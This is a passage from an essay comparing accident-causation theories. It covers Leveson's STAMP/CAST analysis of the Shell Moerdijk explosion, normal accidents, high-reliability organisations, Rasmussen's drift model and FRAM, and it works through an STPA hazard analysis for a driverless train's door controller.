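Leveson concludes that no physical control failed before the vessels burst. The design contained a conflict between keeping liquid out of the flare and letting gas into it. Her conclusion is less certain because the control program reset the system after an earlier high-level alarm that evening but not after the second, and the Safety Board could not find out why. Leveson says in her CAST analysis that the software needs close examination, but in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) she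 describes the missing reset as a design decision. If the program should have reset the system, then a component did fail.

The process control system ran the unit automatically during normal production but gave little help during a restart. The panel operator and his team leader had experience of production, but restarts after a catalyst change came only once every three or four years, and neither man had done one. Operators could not understand the designers' technical manual, so they had written the work instructions by adapting the 2011 version, which was itself adapted from the 2007 version. The manual limited heating to 30°C an hour, but the instructions omitted this limit, and the operators and a process engineer agreed on 50°C an hour.

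The panel operator's screen showed temperatures but not how fast they were rising. At about 21:30 he thought the unit was warming too slowly and added heat. Alarms had been sounding throughout his shift, but levels and flows had also fluctuated in earlier restarts, so he and the team leader assumed the alarms were normal. There were too few temperature sensors to detect the hot zones. The alarm for high reactor temperature sounded 23 seconds before the explosion.

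Shell trained its operators to stabilise, slow down and stop a process that exceeded its limits. During a start-up, however, they could let it run outside those limits if this was not dangerous, which they could judge only if they understood what was causing the alarms. They had the authority and the switches to stop the unit but, given their process model, saw no reason to.

Everyone at Shell believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst, because Shell had heated the two together to 130°C in a 1977 test and seen no reaction. The catalyst's composition later changed. Shell tested a new one in 1999 and 2000, but mainly under production conditions. In 2011 the manufacturer changed its process, which increased the amount of hexavalent chromium compounds in the pellets. The new composition appeared in a safety information sheet, but the manufacturer did not point out the change.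 When Shell Moerdijk assessed the catalyst in 2014, its staff assumed it had the old one's properties and ran no laboratory tests.

There had been warnings before the explosion. Aerossurance's *Moerdijk Explosion*, citing the Safety Board's findings, reports that a reaction ran away at Moerdijk in 1999 after Shell had repeatedly said that this could not happen in that reactor. In 2010 another reaction ran away during heating at a Shell joint venture in Nanhai, China, where the temperature rose hundreds of degrees above what the designers thought possible. Shell's investigators blamed a hydrogen leak. Moerdijk's managers measured process safety mainly by counting leaks, and that count was falling, but it could not have revealed a change in the catalyst.

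The Dutch regulators had limited resources and left companies to identify their own shortcomings. At annual inspections, officials checked that Shell had the right documented procedures and made a few spot checks on whether staff followed them. They did not notice, or did not react, when Shell departed from its own safety management system. The regulators had a goal and legal powers, but they mostly observed paperwork. This also affected the level below them, because inspectors gave Shell's managers no sign that their risk assessments were flawed.

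### What, how and why

Leveson sorts the causes of an accident into three levels. The "what" covers the events and mechanisms that directly produce the loss, such as the runaway reaction and the closed outlet at Moerdijk. The "who and how" covers the conditions behind those events, such as too few sensors and an operator who added heat. The "why" covers the systemic factors that allowed those conditions to exist, such as changes that nobody assessed, incidents that nobody drew the right lesson from, and weak oversight.

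The distinction matters because it affects how widely a remedy applies. Another plant is unlikely to repeat exactly the same sequence of reactions, but other units may also have too few sensors, and poor handling of changes can cause losses anywhere in a company, including in processes that don't involve ethylbenzene. After the accident, Shell added a device to protect this unit from excessive temperature, but the device offers no protection when an assumption goes out of date somewhere else.

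There is less evidence about management, however. The accident report records the minute at which the outlet closed, but it does not explain why staff did not follow Shell's procedure for managing changes. In Leveson's analysis, many of the entries for management are questions she would have asked Shell. These would have been useful to the original investigators, but they leave the explanation of the accident incomplete at the level where she expects the greatest benefit.

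### Does "inadequate control" explain anything?

Leveson writes that in STAMP "the root cause of all accidents is the same", namely that the control structure was inadequate to prevent the loss. Since the structure's purpose is to prevent losses, every loss shows that it was inadequate. If lightning destroyed a plant, for example, an analyst could say that the controls had not handled an outside disturbance. No accident could therefore falsify the statement. Heinrich's claim that unsafe acts cause 88% of accidents was badly supported, but it could be falsified.

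This objection is correct about the general statement, but in 2004 Leveson made the more modest claim that systems theory is a *useful* way to analyse accidents. A framework can be useful without being falsifiable, as long as it leads people to specific claims they can check, and the Moerdijk analysis contains several such claims.

Leveson's list of unsafe control actions includes the operators not activating the emergency depressuring system. The Safety Board judged that activating it would most likely have made no difference. The system was designed to relieve the pressure within half an hour, but the pressure that night rose in about two minutes. The missing control action therefore probably did not cause the explosion.

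The closed outlet to the flare is a stronger candidate. At Nanhai, staff opened the equivalent outlet early enough to prevent a dangerous build-up of pressure, and the reactor survived. The comparison is imperfect, because staff there had also circulated the liquid for six hours before heating, a pump failure had happened to help, and nitrogen could reach both reactors.

The design figure for the nitrogen flow, which was less than a third of what the plate needed, is a harder case. Leveson asks whether better feedback could have exposed the error or whether the scientific knowledge did not yet exist. If engineers could not have known the right figure, calling the error a failure of control adds nothing to saying that they did not know it.

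Even a correct account of the weak controls does not explain why the explosion happened in 2014. Staff had also found the unit difficult to control during the 2011 restart, but it did not explode then. To explain the difference, an investigator needs to know the particular events and chemistry, including the new catalyst. Leveson accepts that accidents usually follow some change, and analysts using CAST examine how the system changed over time as well as how its controls were arranged.

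Hindsight can also distort the analysis. Leveson assigned responsibilities to Shell's departments partly by assumption, and argued that mistakes in doing so would matter little because somebody ought to have had each responsibility. That is reasonable if the aim is to improve the plant. But an analyst who knows how an accident ended can always think of a control that would have stopped it, and then report that it was missing. In early trials of STAMP on the helicopter shootdown, a lost satellite and a contaminated water supply, Leveson and her colleagues found more causal factors than the official reports did. Their longer lists may be more complete, or they may include more factors that made no difference. A fairer test is whether analysts who do not know the outcome can find the flaws in advance.

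### Is a component failure a failure of control?

Leveson and Thomas describe a tank that bursts. Moisture gets in, the metal corrodes and weakens, and the operating pressure ruptures it. An analyst using STAMP would accept every link in this chain of failures and then ask why the designers allowed so small a margin, or why inspectors did not find the corrosion. The control analysis adds an explanation of why the weakness was still there when the tank burst.

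This is Leveson's own position. STAMP includes component failures as one of several ways a constraint can be violated, and it keeps the chain of events as a special case. Engineers still need strong materials, maintenance and redundancy. In the 2026 paper, she says the new approach extends the old assumptions and "does not throw out" any of them.

STAMP does, however, replace the traditional engineering definition of risk, which combines the probability of failures with the severity of their effects. Leveson defines risk by how well the controls enforce the safety constraints, but gives no unit for measuring this. She has good reason to distrust the probabilities, since nobody at Shell would have assigned a meaningful one to a reaction they thought impossible. But some decisions depend on how often failures happen. A control analysis can show a plant owner considering a second relief valve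 that both valves might be too small for a runaway reaction, or that the same neglected maintenance could disable both. The owner still needs failure data to estimate how often the first valve is likely to stick.

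## How do other theories of system accidents differ from the control model?

Others had looked beyond failing parts before Leveson. Charles Perrow, a Yale sociologist, had argued that some systems will have accidents however well people run them. Researchers at Berkeley then studied organisations that seemed to contradict him. Jens Rasmussen, whose three levels of behaviour shaped the study of human error, asked why safe practices weaken over time. Erik Hollnagel, a critic of "human error" as a category, doubted that accidents need a special explanation.

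### Normal accidents

Perrow developed his theory after the Three Mile Island accident. *Accidents, Normal* (Perrow, 2001) attributes the accident to four failures, one in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any of the four alone. Together, the failures produced correct but misleading readings. The operators made matters worse by following their training, and over half of the reactor core melted.

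He explains such accidents by two properties of the system. Interactions are complex when parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can readily see. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one, for example, so trouble can travel backwards. On an assembly line, a fault in the middle will not combine unexpectedly with a fault near the end. Coupling is tight when the process cannot wait, the steps have a fixed order and there is little slack. Perrow places systems on a chart with these two dimensions:

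| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams | Nuclear power plants, chemical plants |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities |

Perrow uses the term "system accident" for an accident in which small failures combine in a way that baffles the operators, then spread before they work out what is happening. This can happen in a nuclear plant. He calls such accidents "normal" because the possibility is built into the system, even if they rarely happen. A dam failure is different because engineers can understand its cause, even though they may be unable to stop the damage from spreading. Universities are full of unplanned interactions, but problems there are less likely to spread because, for example, somebody can usually stand in for an absent teacher.

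These plants also need two conflicting kinds of management. They need central command because tight coupling leaves no time to consult, but they also need local discretion because the plants are complex and only the people close to the equipment can make sense of a strange combination of faults. Perrow doubts that one organisation can provide both. He concludes that society should abandon, shrink or redesign any such system that could kill hundreds of people at once or contaminate a large area.

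The theory covers fewer disasters than its reputation suggests. Perrow does not count Bhopal, Chernobyl, the Challenger shuttle or the Exxon Valdez oil spill as system accidents, because he thinks people made large, avoidable mistakes in all of them. The theory is also hard to refute, since a complex, tightly coupled plant that has had no system accident may still have one later. Perrow does cite a study by Wolf and Berniker that measured complexity and coupling in the petrochemical industry and supported his theory. He also accepted some evidence against applying the theory too widely. When computers rolled over to the year 2000, many small systems failed but the failures stayed isolated, and he concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought.

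### Can design prevent them?

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) reject Perrow's pessimism in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. They agree with him that redundancy can backfire. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But Leveson and her colleagues say that redundancy is the only engineering remedy Perrow considers, and that better ones make a system simpler. Engineers can replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, or separate parts that need not affect each other. They can also limit the harm without foreseeing every cause, as shipbuilders do when they provide lifeboats.

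This is a good argument against the claim that every safety measure adds complexity, but it is not entirely fair to Perrow, who also recommends decoupling. He complains that there is no engineering need to store spent fuel on top of a reactor, and notes that air traffic controllers reduced coupling in their system by separating aircraft into lanes.

The remaining disagreement is about what to do when the simpler design is too inefficient. Perrow says that Canada's reactors are reportedly more forgiving than American ones but much less efficient. Dulac and colleagues accept that engineers cannot decide alone how much risk to accept for greater efficiency. They think a control analysis can show how to make a hazardous plant safer. Perrow would add that the plant may still not be safe enough to justify building it.

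### High-reliability organisations

The Berkeley researchers Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts studied US Navy aircraft carriers at sea. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987) starts from the view that most organisations doing hazardous work under tight coupling will eventually fail spectacularly. The researchers acknowledge that this view seems well grounded in experience and theory, and ask how carriers nevertheless launch and land aircraft with few disasters.

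A carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, but the researchers were surprised by how flexibly the crew worked from day to day. According to Rasmussen's account of their findings, the crew is organised by rank in routine business, more loosely when flying is intense, and in a third way in emergencies. During intense flying, crew members' duties overlap so that one person can catch another's error. At least three people control the setting of the gear that stops a landing aircraft. The most junior sailor can call off a landing, and anyone who sees a problem has to deal with it until it is solved or someone better placed takes over.

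The Berkeley group found similar habits in air traffic control and power grid operations. Researchers in this field also stressed agreement on safety goals and learning from simulations and stories, because trial and error is too dangerous in these organisations. If they are right, organisations can resolve Perrow's dilemma in practice by switching between central and local control as conditions change.

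Scott Sagan disagreed after examining accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system. Perrow, who is not neutral because he proposed one of the two theories, reports that Sagan tested both on these cases and found high-reliability theory inadequate. Units protected their own interests, training was often ineffective, and people learned the wrong lessons from accidents or learned nothing. Sagan also argued that backup devices may do more harm than good.

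Dulac and colleagues object that the Berkeley group studied the wrong systems to refute Perrow. Air traffic control is loosely coupled because it is divided into sectors with limited contact between them. They argue that a carrier in peacetime can delay or divert aircraft, and that its crew has no goal that competes with landing them safely. Yet the Berkeley group describes carrier flying as having the greatest tension between safety and efficiency of all the activities it studied. Dulac and colleagues also quote La Porte and a co-author as saying that people in such organisations know almost everything technical about their work, whereas the Berkeley group wrote in its carrier study that no one can know every task needed to fly the aircraft. Both statements could be true if the crew understands each machine well but nobody can follow everything at once. In that case carriers are more complex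 than Dulac and colleagues allow, though their technology is still much better understood than the space shuttle's.

Another problem is deciding which organisations belong in the category. Under one definition, an organisation qualifies if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. Dulac and colleagues reply that almost any hazardous activity passes this test if every second counts as an opportunity to fail, and that researchers should compare accident rates instead. Carrier landings have a relatively high accident rate. The opening chapter of *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book on this research, adds that the original teams studied parts of larger organisations, which may not represent the whole. Good habits can also disappear quickly. APSF (2003), a patient safety foundation's newsletter, argues that the crew of the submarine Greeneville lost its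 culture of reliability within hours. A sonar operator and a technician failed to question their captain, although their jobs required it.

High-reliability research differs from STAMP partly in terminology. If an operator prevents an explosion by ignoring a procedure, high-reliability researchers call the behaviour reliable, while Leveson's group calls it unreliable but safe because the operator departed from the specification. The wording used by Leveson's group is more useful to a designer, who needs to know that the procedure was wrong. But the Berkeley studies describe in more detail how a crew keeps its picture of the situation accurate as the situation changes, which appears only as a label in a control diagram.

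### Drift towards the boundary

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. The company goes bankrupt if work crosses the first, the workload becomes unacceptable if it crosses the second, and an accident may happen if it crosses the third. Managers push for efficiency, which moves work away from bankruptcy, and workers look for easier methods, which moves it away from overload. Both pressures push work towards the boundary where accidents may happen.

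Several layers of defence can hide this movement. When someone breaches one layer, nothing visible happens, so the breach becomes normal. Whether one person's shortcut is safe then depends on shortcuts others have taken elsewhere. When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized at Zeebrugge, heavy equipment, overloaded lorries and too many passengers had reduced its stability. The company had moved the ship to a different berth, which changed the docking procedure, and managers were pressing the crew to hurry. The people making these decisions worked in separate places and could not see how their choices combined.

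Perrow thinks the purest system accidents happen without any pressure to produce. Rasmussen thinks this pressure creates the conditions for an accident, which an ordinary variation in somebody's behaviour then triggers. If a safety measure had blocked that trigger, another would probably have caused the accident later.

To map such influences, Rasmussen and Inge Svedung developed the AcciMap. The analyst starts with the critical event, at which people lost control of the hazard, and adds what followed from it. The next step is to work backwards and upwards, asking what made each event possible and which decisions shaped those conditions. Each answer goes on one of six levels, and arrows join it to whatever it influenced. Rasmussen's example is a lorry that spilled oil into a drinking water supply:

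| Level | Entries in the oil spill |
|---|---|
| 1. Government policy and budgeting | National transport policy |
| 2. Regulators and associations | Rules on transporting dangerous goods |
| 3. Local government planning and budgeting | Road maintenance and the money for it |
| 4. Company planning | Transport schedules, competition between firms |
| 5. Physical processes and people's actions | Lorry goes into the ditch, tank ruptures, oil reaches the reservoir |
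| 6. Equipment and surroundings | Difficult road, boulder at the roadside |

An investigator reading the map upwards might ask why the lorry was on a bad road and find a tight schedule, then ask why the schedule was tight and find competition. This makes it harder to end the inquiry at the driver. The map does not show what information each decision-maker received, which a control structure would show as feedback. Rasmussen warned that causal trees record particular cases and do not model how a system works.

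His theory is nonetheless the closest of the four to STAMP. He too treats risk management as a control problem, and wants analysts to identify each controller, its goals and the information it has about the state of the system. He differs most from Leveson over remedies. He argues that widening the safety margin may achieve little because people adapt, and cites research on anti-lock brakes, whose benefit drivers partly cancelled by changing how they drove. He also argues that safety campaigns work only while someone keeps them up. He prefers to make the boundary visible and let people practise working near it.

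*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer model that reproduces the drift. This shows that the theory is consistent, but it is weak evidence that real organisations behave this way, because the modellers built in the pressures Rasmussen had assumed. Not every change fits the theory. At Moerdijk, the boundary moved towards the workers as well, because the manufacturer altered the catalyst and made an established practice more dangerous.

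### FRAM and everyday variation

Hollnagel starts with work that goes well. In the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), an analyst describes an activity as a set of functions, meaning things that people, organisations or machines have to do. Hollnagel (2018), in *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, teaches it with instant noodles. Each function has up to six aspects:

| Aspect | Meaning | Example |
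|---|---|---|
| Input | What the function transforms, or what starts it | Noodles covered with boiling water, which start the wait |
| Output | The result | Tender noodles |
| Precondition | What must be true beforehand | A half-open lid, before pouring |
| Resource | What the function needs or uses up | A timer, during the wait |
| Control | What guides or regulates it | The filling instructions |
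| Time | When it happens or how long it takes | Two to three minutes |

The output of one function becomes an aspect of another, which couples the two. Pouring produces covered noodles, which are the signal to start waiting. The analyst then asks how each output usually varies. It may come early, late or never, and may be precise, acceptable or too imprecise to use as it is.

Suppose the cook answers the door after boiling the kettle, so the water cools a little. He pours slightly less than usual, though still close to the line. He is hungry and waits only two minutes, the shortest time printed on the lid. On other days he has done each of these things separately and the noodles were fine. Today he does all three and the noodles are hard. If he had noticed that the water was cooler, he could have waited longer to compensate. Hollnagel calls the harmful combination functional resonance, by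 analogy with small pushes that make a swing go high. In a factory or a hospital, the same kind of coincidence could injure someone.

Hollnagel calls such outcomes "non-causal", which goes too far. Cool water and a short wait did cause the hard noodles, though nobody would have called either one a failure at the time. He also claims that FRAM, unlike other methods, has no built-in model of the system. Yet it starts from four principles about how events happen, including that success and failure have the same sources, and these guide what an analyst looks for.

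An analyst using STAMP could explain the lunch too. The instructions set a waiting time without regard to temperature, and the cook had no feedback about tenderness until he ate. The control was inadequate even though no part of it broke down. FRAM is better at prompting the analyst to ask about the kettle and the door. It helps less in deciding how much variation is too much because, according to Hollnagel, there is no generally accepted way to quantify variability. ICAO's *FRAM* (2024), guidance from the UN aviation agency, nevertheless presents the method to aviation safety experts.

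### Can one diagram show how people work?

Rasmussen observes that people almost never follow rules and instructions exactly. Civil servants can strike by "working-according-to-rules", because their offices depend on informal adjustments. Hollnagel therefore distinguishes work as managers imagine it from work as people do it, and prefers to model what people do. He does not arrange functions in a hierarchy, because he thinks a method should not fix in advance how the parts of an activity are related.

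A control structure can include informal practices, but much of the evidence for it comes from documents, as in Leveson's analysis of Moerdijk. The carrier is harder to analyze because the crew changes who reports to whom during a single day. An analyst would need to diagram at least three control structures and examine the moments when the crew switches between them.

FRAM handles such changes by separating a general model of all the possible couplings from the couplings that occur on a particular occasion. But the general model also depends on what workers tell the analyst, and the analyst has to limit what it includes. Hollnagel stops at functions he can assume will stay constant during the activity. If one of them changes, as the catalyst did at Moerdijk, an analyst who had treated it as background would miss the change.

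The absence of a hierarchy also has a drawback, because a hierarchical control structure shows who has the authority and duty to enforce a constraint. A company designing a new plant has to decide this before there is any everyday work to observe.

### Constraints or the capacity to adapt?

Hollnagel is wary of finding the causes of accidents and removing them. If the same adjustments produce both good and bad outcomes, forbidding them may also prevent the work from going well. He sees safety as people's ability to succeed under changing conditions, a view he calls Safety-II, whereas STAMP treats it as keeping the system within its constraints.

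The two theories are more similar than they sound, because a safety constraint is not a rule for workers. Leveson's group itself points out that the operators at Three Mile Island followed their training, while operators elsewhere have prevented accidents by ignoring procedures. A system may rely on workers' ability to adapt to meet its constraints.

The disagreement is greater when nobody knows the right constraint in advance. Designers cannot enforce a limit they have not thought of, so they must rely on someone noticing a problem and responding well. But adaptation can make things worse, as when the panel operator at Moerdijk added heat to speed up a slow warm-up. More freedom to adapt would not have helped him without better information.

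Rasmussen's proposal works only if designers can find the boundary of safe operation and workers can cope when they are near it. He thought analysts could already identify the conditions for safe operation in well-structured, tightly coupled plants with technical defences, but he wrote in 1997 that doing so for less structured work was still a research problem.

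## How is a hazard analysis built on the control model?

STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, uses the same accident model as CAST, but it looks for possible losses in advance, ideally before engineers have settled the design, whereas CAST starts from a loss that has already happened. Leveson and Thomas divide STPA into four steps: the analyst decides which losses to prevent, draws the control structure, finds the control actions that could lead to a hazard, and works out how those actions could occur.

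Train doors are a common teaching example. *An STPA Primer* (Leveson and Thomas, 2013) analyses an automatic door controller for a train with a crew. Suppose a metro operator wants such a controller for a train with no staff on board. One computer drives the train, another opens and closes the doors, and staff in a control centre watch several trains at once.

### Step 1: Losses, hazards and constraints

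The loss to prevent is death or injury. The primer lists three hazards, given here with slight changes of wording:

- H-1: A door closes on a person in the doorway.
- H-2: A door is open while the train is moving, or while the train is standing with no platform outside that door and no need to evacuate.
- H-3: People cannot leave the train in an emergency.

Each entry describes a state of the system without specifying its cause. "The door sensor fails" would be a bad entry because it would focus the analysis on sensors before anyone had asked whether they were the problem.

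To get the safety constraints, the analyst reverses each hazard:

- SC-1: A door must not close on a person in the doorway. [H-1]
- SC-2: A door must stay closed while the train is moving, and wherever there is no platform outside it, unless people have to evacuate a stopped train. [H-2]
- SC-3: People must be able to leave the train in an emergency. [H-3]

Constraints can also state what must happen if a hazard occurs anyway:

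- SC-4: If a door does close on a person, the system must detect this and free the person. [H-1]

SC-4 does not mention a sensor or a member of staff. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming a solution this early, because designers may then overlook a better one.

### Step 2: The control structure

The control centre is at the top of the structure. Its staff can command the driving computer to hold the train and the door controller to open the doors for an evacuation. These two computers are one level down. The driving computer starts and brakes the train, and the door controller commands the motors that move the doors. Neither computer commands the other, but they exchange information.

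The analyst uses each controller's responsibilities to work out what feedback it needs. The door controller must not close a door on anyone, so its process model has to include whether the doorway is clear, and it needs feedback about this. In the primer, this feedback comes from a light curtain, which is a set of beams across the doorway, and a sensor that registers when something pushes against the door.

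| Controller | Control action | Feedback and other information it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Control-centre staff | Hold the train, order an evacuation | Alarms, camera pictures, calls from passengers |
| Driving computer | Start, brake | Speed, position, whether all doors are closed and locked |
| Door controller | Open doors | Train speed, platform alignment, emergencies, obstructions, door position |
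| Door controller | Close doors | Obstructions, emergencies, readiness to depart, door position |

The primer also gives the door controller separate commands to stop opening and stop closing. It is simpler to treat "open doors" and "close doors" as commands that last as long as the motor runs.

### Step 3: Unsafe control actions

Designers would leave out a door command that was always unsafe, so each entry has to state the context that makes the action unsafe. Opening the doors, for example, is necessary at a platform but dangerous in a tunnel at speed. A complete entry gives the controller, the type of unsafe action, the action itself, the context and the hazard, as in "The door controller provides 'open doors' while the train is moving [H-2]".

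The primer fills in the table for "open doors" only. Applying the same procedure to "close doors", and adding a few cases for "open doors", gives this:

| Type | Open doors | Close doors |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The train has stopped and people must evacuate [H-3]. The train is standing at a platform and a person is caught in the door [H-1]. | The train is about to leave with a door open [H-2]. |
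| Provided | The train is moving [H-2]. The train is standing away from a platform and nobody needs to evacuate [H-2]. The train is standing at a platform, but the command goes to the doors on the other side [H-2]. | A person is in the doorway [H-1]. People are still leaving the train in an evacuation [H-3]. |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | Too early: the train is pulling in but has not yet halted [H-2]. Too late: the train stopped in an emergency more than X seconds ago [H-3]. | Wrong order: before the warning chime, while passengers are boarding [H-1]. Too late: the train has already started to move [H-2]. |
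| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Too soon: people must evacuate and the gap is still too narrow to get through [H-3]. Too long: the train is starting to move [H-2]. | Too soon: the train is about to leave and the door is not yet locked [H-2]. Too long: the door is already pressing on a person [H-1]. |

Reversing an entry gives a constraint on the controller, such as "The door controller must not provide 'open doors' while the train is moving".

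Leveson and Thomas include the door controller's failure to close a door in the analysis, even if the driving computer is designed to prevent the vehicle from starting with a door open. They keep such entries because the safeguard might not work, and because nobody would design the door controller to rely on it.

To check for missing entries, the primer lists every combination of the relevant conditions. For "open doors" not provided, the four conditions are whether the train is moving, whether there is an emergency, whether the train is at a platform, and whether a person is in the doorway. Each condition has two values, which makes 16 contexts, but the analyst needs only six rows. One row covers the eight contexts in which the train is moving, because keeping the doors shut then never creates a hazard. Another covers the four in which the train has stopped in an emergency, because keeping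 them shut is then always hazardous. The remaining four contexts need a row each.

When Thomas's procedure was new, he and Leveson tried it on tables that experts had already reviewed, and they always found missing entries. But the procedure covers only the conditions that the analyst thought to include, and the analyst can still misjudge a row.

Listing combinations also reveals conflicts. If there is a fire while the train is moving, passengers could fall out if the doors open, but they are trapped with the smoke if the doors stay shut. No rule for the door controller resolves this. The primer suggests letting passengers escape into the next carriage while the train brakes, which places requirements on the carriage layout and the braking system.

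### Step 4: Loss scenarios

A loss scenario explains how a hazard could occur. In some scenarios the controller issues an unsafe control action, and in others it issues the right action but the system does not carry it out properly. This division comes from Leveson and Thomas's 2018 handbook, and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) still uses it.

For the entry "The door controller provides 'open doors' while the train is moving", one possible reason is that the controller's process model wrongly shows the train as stopped. The analyst then has to explain how the model could become wrong.

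Suppose the controller has three speed sensors, as in the primer, that all measure how fast a wheel is turning. The rails are icy, and the train's wheels lock when it brakes for a station. It slides along the platform at 10 km/h. The speed sensors correctly report that the wheels are not turning, and another sensor correctly reports a platform alongside. The controller therefore treats the train as stopped in the right place and opens the doors. No sensor has failed, and a fourth wheel sensor would not help.

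Leveson and Thomas describe a similar problem with an aircraft's automatic brakes. While the anti-skid system is active, the measured wheel speed may briefly drop to zero. The brake controller may then treat the aircraft as stationary and not brake.

The scenario leads to a requirement that engineers can test (the figures here and in the next requirement are only illustrative):

> The door controller must not issue "open doors" until a speed measurement that does not depend on the wheels has stayed below 0.5 km/h for one second.

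A tester can set the wheel sensors to zero, the platform sensor to "aligned" and the independent measurement to 10 km/h, then check that the motors receive no command. A requirement such as "The controller must know whether the train is moving" would be too vague to test. *A Systematic and Semi-Automatic Safety-Based Test Case Generation Approach* (2016) uses the same train door to show how software can help derive such tests. In one of its critical combinations, the door is open, the train is stopped and aligned, and a person is in the doorway, so the software must not close the door.

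Under the new requirement, the doors stay shut if the independent speed measurement fails on a burning train that has stopped [H-3]. The analyst has to go back to the table and provide another way for people to get out.

A way out is also necessary when the controller does the right thing. Suppose the train has stopped and people must evacuate. The controller issues "open doors", but the fire has cut the power to a door motor, so that door stays shut [H-3]. If nothing reports the door's position, the controller may carry on as if the door had opened. Leveson and Thomas name this as a common flaw in control algorithms. The resulting requirement has two parts:

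> If a door has not opened within three seconds of an evacuation command, the door controller must report that door to the control centre. When the train has stopped, a passenger must be able to open any door by hand within ten seconds, without electric power.

Engineers can test it by cutting the power to one door of a stopped train, issuing the command and timing both parts. *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (2017) likewise requires manual opening in an emergency, but only after the train has stopped. A handle that worked at full speed would reintroduce H-2.

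Leveson and Thomas say that the most common mistake in this step is to list single causes, such as "sensor failure" or "loss of power". Such a list would miss the sliding train, which requires a combination of ice, locked wheels and a platform alongside.

### Removing the attendant

Suppose the metro's older trains carry an attendant, like the conductor in *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* whose request closes the doors. When the operator removes the attendant, the analyst can cross that role out of the control structure and check every arrow that was connected to it. Arrows that ran down from the attendant were control actions, which someone else may now have to issue, and arrows that ran up were observations, which someone else may need.

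| Attendant's duty | What the attendant could observe | What the attendant could do | Who has the duty now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the doors to close | Passengers still heading for the door | Wait | Door controller, using a timer and the light curtain |
| Free a person caught in a door | Shouting, a coat in the door | Reopen the door, stop the train, pull the person clear | Door controller at a platform, nobody between stations |
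| Look along the train before it leaves | A person between the train and the platform | Refuse to let the train leave | Nobody |
| Lead an evacuation | Smoke, a train on the next track | Choose the safe side, open the doors, direct people | Control-centre staff, using cameras and loudspeakers |

The new holder named in the last column must still meet the four conditions for control: a goal, the power to act, a model of the process and a way to observe it. The door controller can wait before closing the doors, but a light curtain does not detect a wheelchair user who is two metres away and heading for the door. Control-centre staff can open the doors in an evacuation, but they cannot tell which side is safe if smoke blocks the cameras' view, and they may be dealing with another train at the time.

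The analyst can find duties that nobody holds by tracing each safety constraint to the controllers responsible for it. SC-4 requires the system to free a person caught in a door. At a platform, the door controller can do this by reopening the door. For a train stopped between stations, the primer marks keeping the door closed as safe, because opening it might drop the person onto the track. According to a footnote, this entry assumes that the system alerts a crew member to help. With no crew on board, that assumption is false and nobody fulfils SC-4.

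One solution is to let control-centre staff see the door through a camera, talk to the passenger and release that door by a few centimetres. But releasing a door is a new control action that needs its own row in the table, since staff could release the wrong door or act too late.

Tracing in the other direction, from duties to hazards, can show that the list of hazards is incomplete. The attendant looked along the train before it left, but this duty does not fully match H-1, H-2 or H-3. A person between the train and the platform is not in a doorway, and every door may be closed and locked. Leveson and Thomas say that an unsafe control action that matches no hazard may mean that one is missing, and the same reasoning applies to a duty. The analyst should add H-4: "The train moves while a person is caught in a door or is between the train and the platform".

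*Safety Analysis and Design Improvement* (2025), an MIT thesis, applied STPA to the automation announced for Japan's Tokaido Shinkansen, a high-speed line. In one of its scenarios, a train departs with an undetected passenger between the train and the platform doors. Preventing that departure is mainly the job of the driving computer, which must not start the train until it has confirmation that the gap is clear.

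The analyst can reassign only the duties that somebody has listed. Rule books may leave out much of what attendants do, such as watching a drunk passenger near the platform edge, so it helps to observe attendants at work, as Hollnagel would recommend. Even reassigning every duty on a complete list would not replace everything attendants contribute, because human controllers can invent a new procedure in a situation nobody predicted, which the primer counts as an advantage.

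### Where the analyst has to use judgement

Analysts choose where to draw the system boundary. Leveson and Thomas recommend drawing it around the things designers can influence, but these vary from one designer to another. A door manufacturer might treat the movement of the train as somebody else's concern. *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* draws the boundary more widely and makes the door system responsible for keeping the train from moving while its doors are unlocked. If one company supplies the train and another the platform doors, each may assume that the other is responsible for the gap between the train and the platform doors.

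The choice of losses also affects the results. In the primer, doors that stay shut at a platform are not hazardous if there is no emergency and nobody is in the doorway. If the operator counts inconvenience to passengers as a loss, the same event becomes an unsafe control action.

Too much detail makes the analysis unmanageable. The primer's more detailed table replaces the four general conditions with ten sensor readings. If each reading has only two values, there are 1,024 combinations instead of 16. In the primer, a computer generates and simplifies such tables, because asking engineers to work through them by hand would be unreasonable.

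Too little detail can hide a hazard. The primer defines an emergency as any condition that requires passengers to evacuate. Suppose the train is stopped at a smoke-filled platform, while the air inside is clean. By that definition there is no emergency on the train, so the table lists opening the doors as safe. To catch the error, the analyst has to add the condition of the platform to the table and a new hazard to the list.

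The analyst also has to decide when to stop looking for causes. The primer's rule is to stop once an effective remedy is available. If an independent speed measurement deals with the sliding train whether ice, wet leaves or a faulty brake locked the wheels, the analyst doesn't need to know which it was. But if the independent sensor is a radar, and a winter storm can both ice the rails and cover the radar with snow, the analyst has stopped too soon.

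According to the primer, finding scenarios takes more thought and experience than any other part of STPA, and it is the part the method helps with least. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for scenarios so that beginners do not get stuck and reviewers can find gaps. *STPA Scenarios New Approach* lists "less dependence on who is doing the analysis" among the aims, which implies that results have depended on the analyst.

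Like the accident model behind it, STPA gives no probabilities. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking the results by the losses they could lead to, but this does not distinguish the sliding train from the jammed door, because both could lead to death or injury.

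## Does the control model find more than the older methods?

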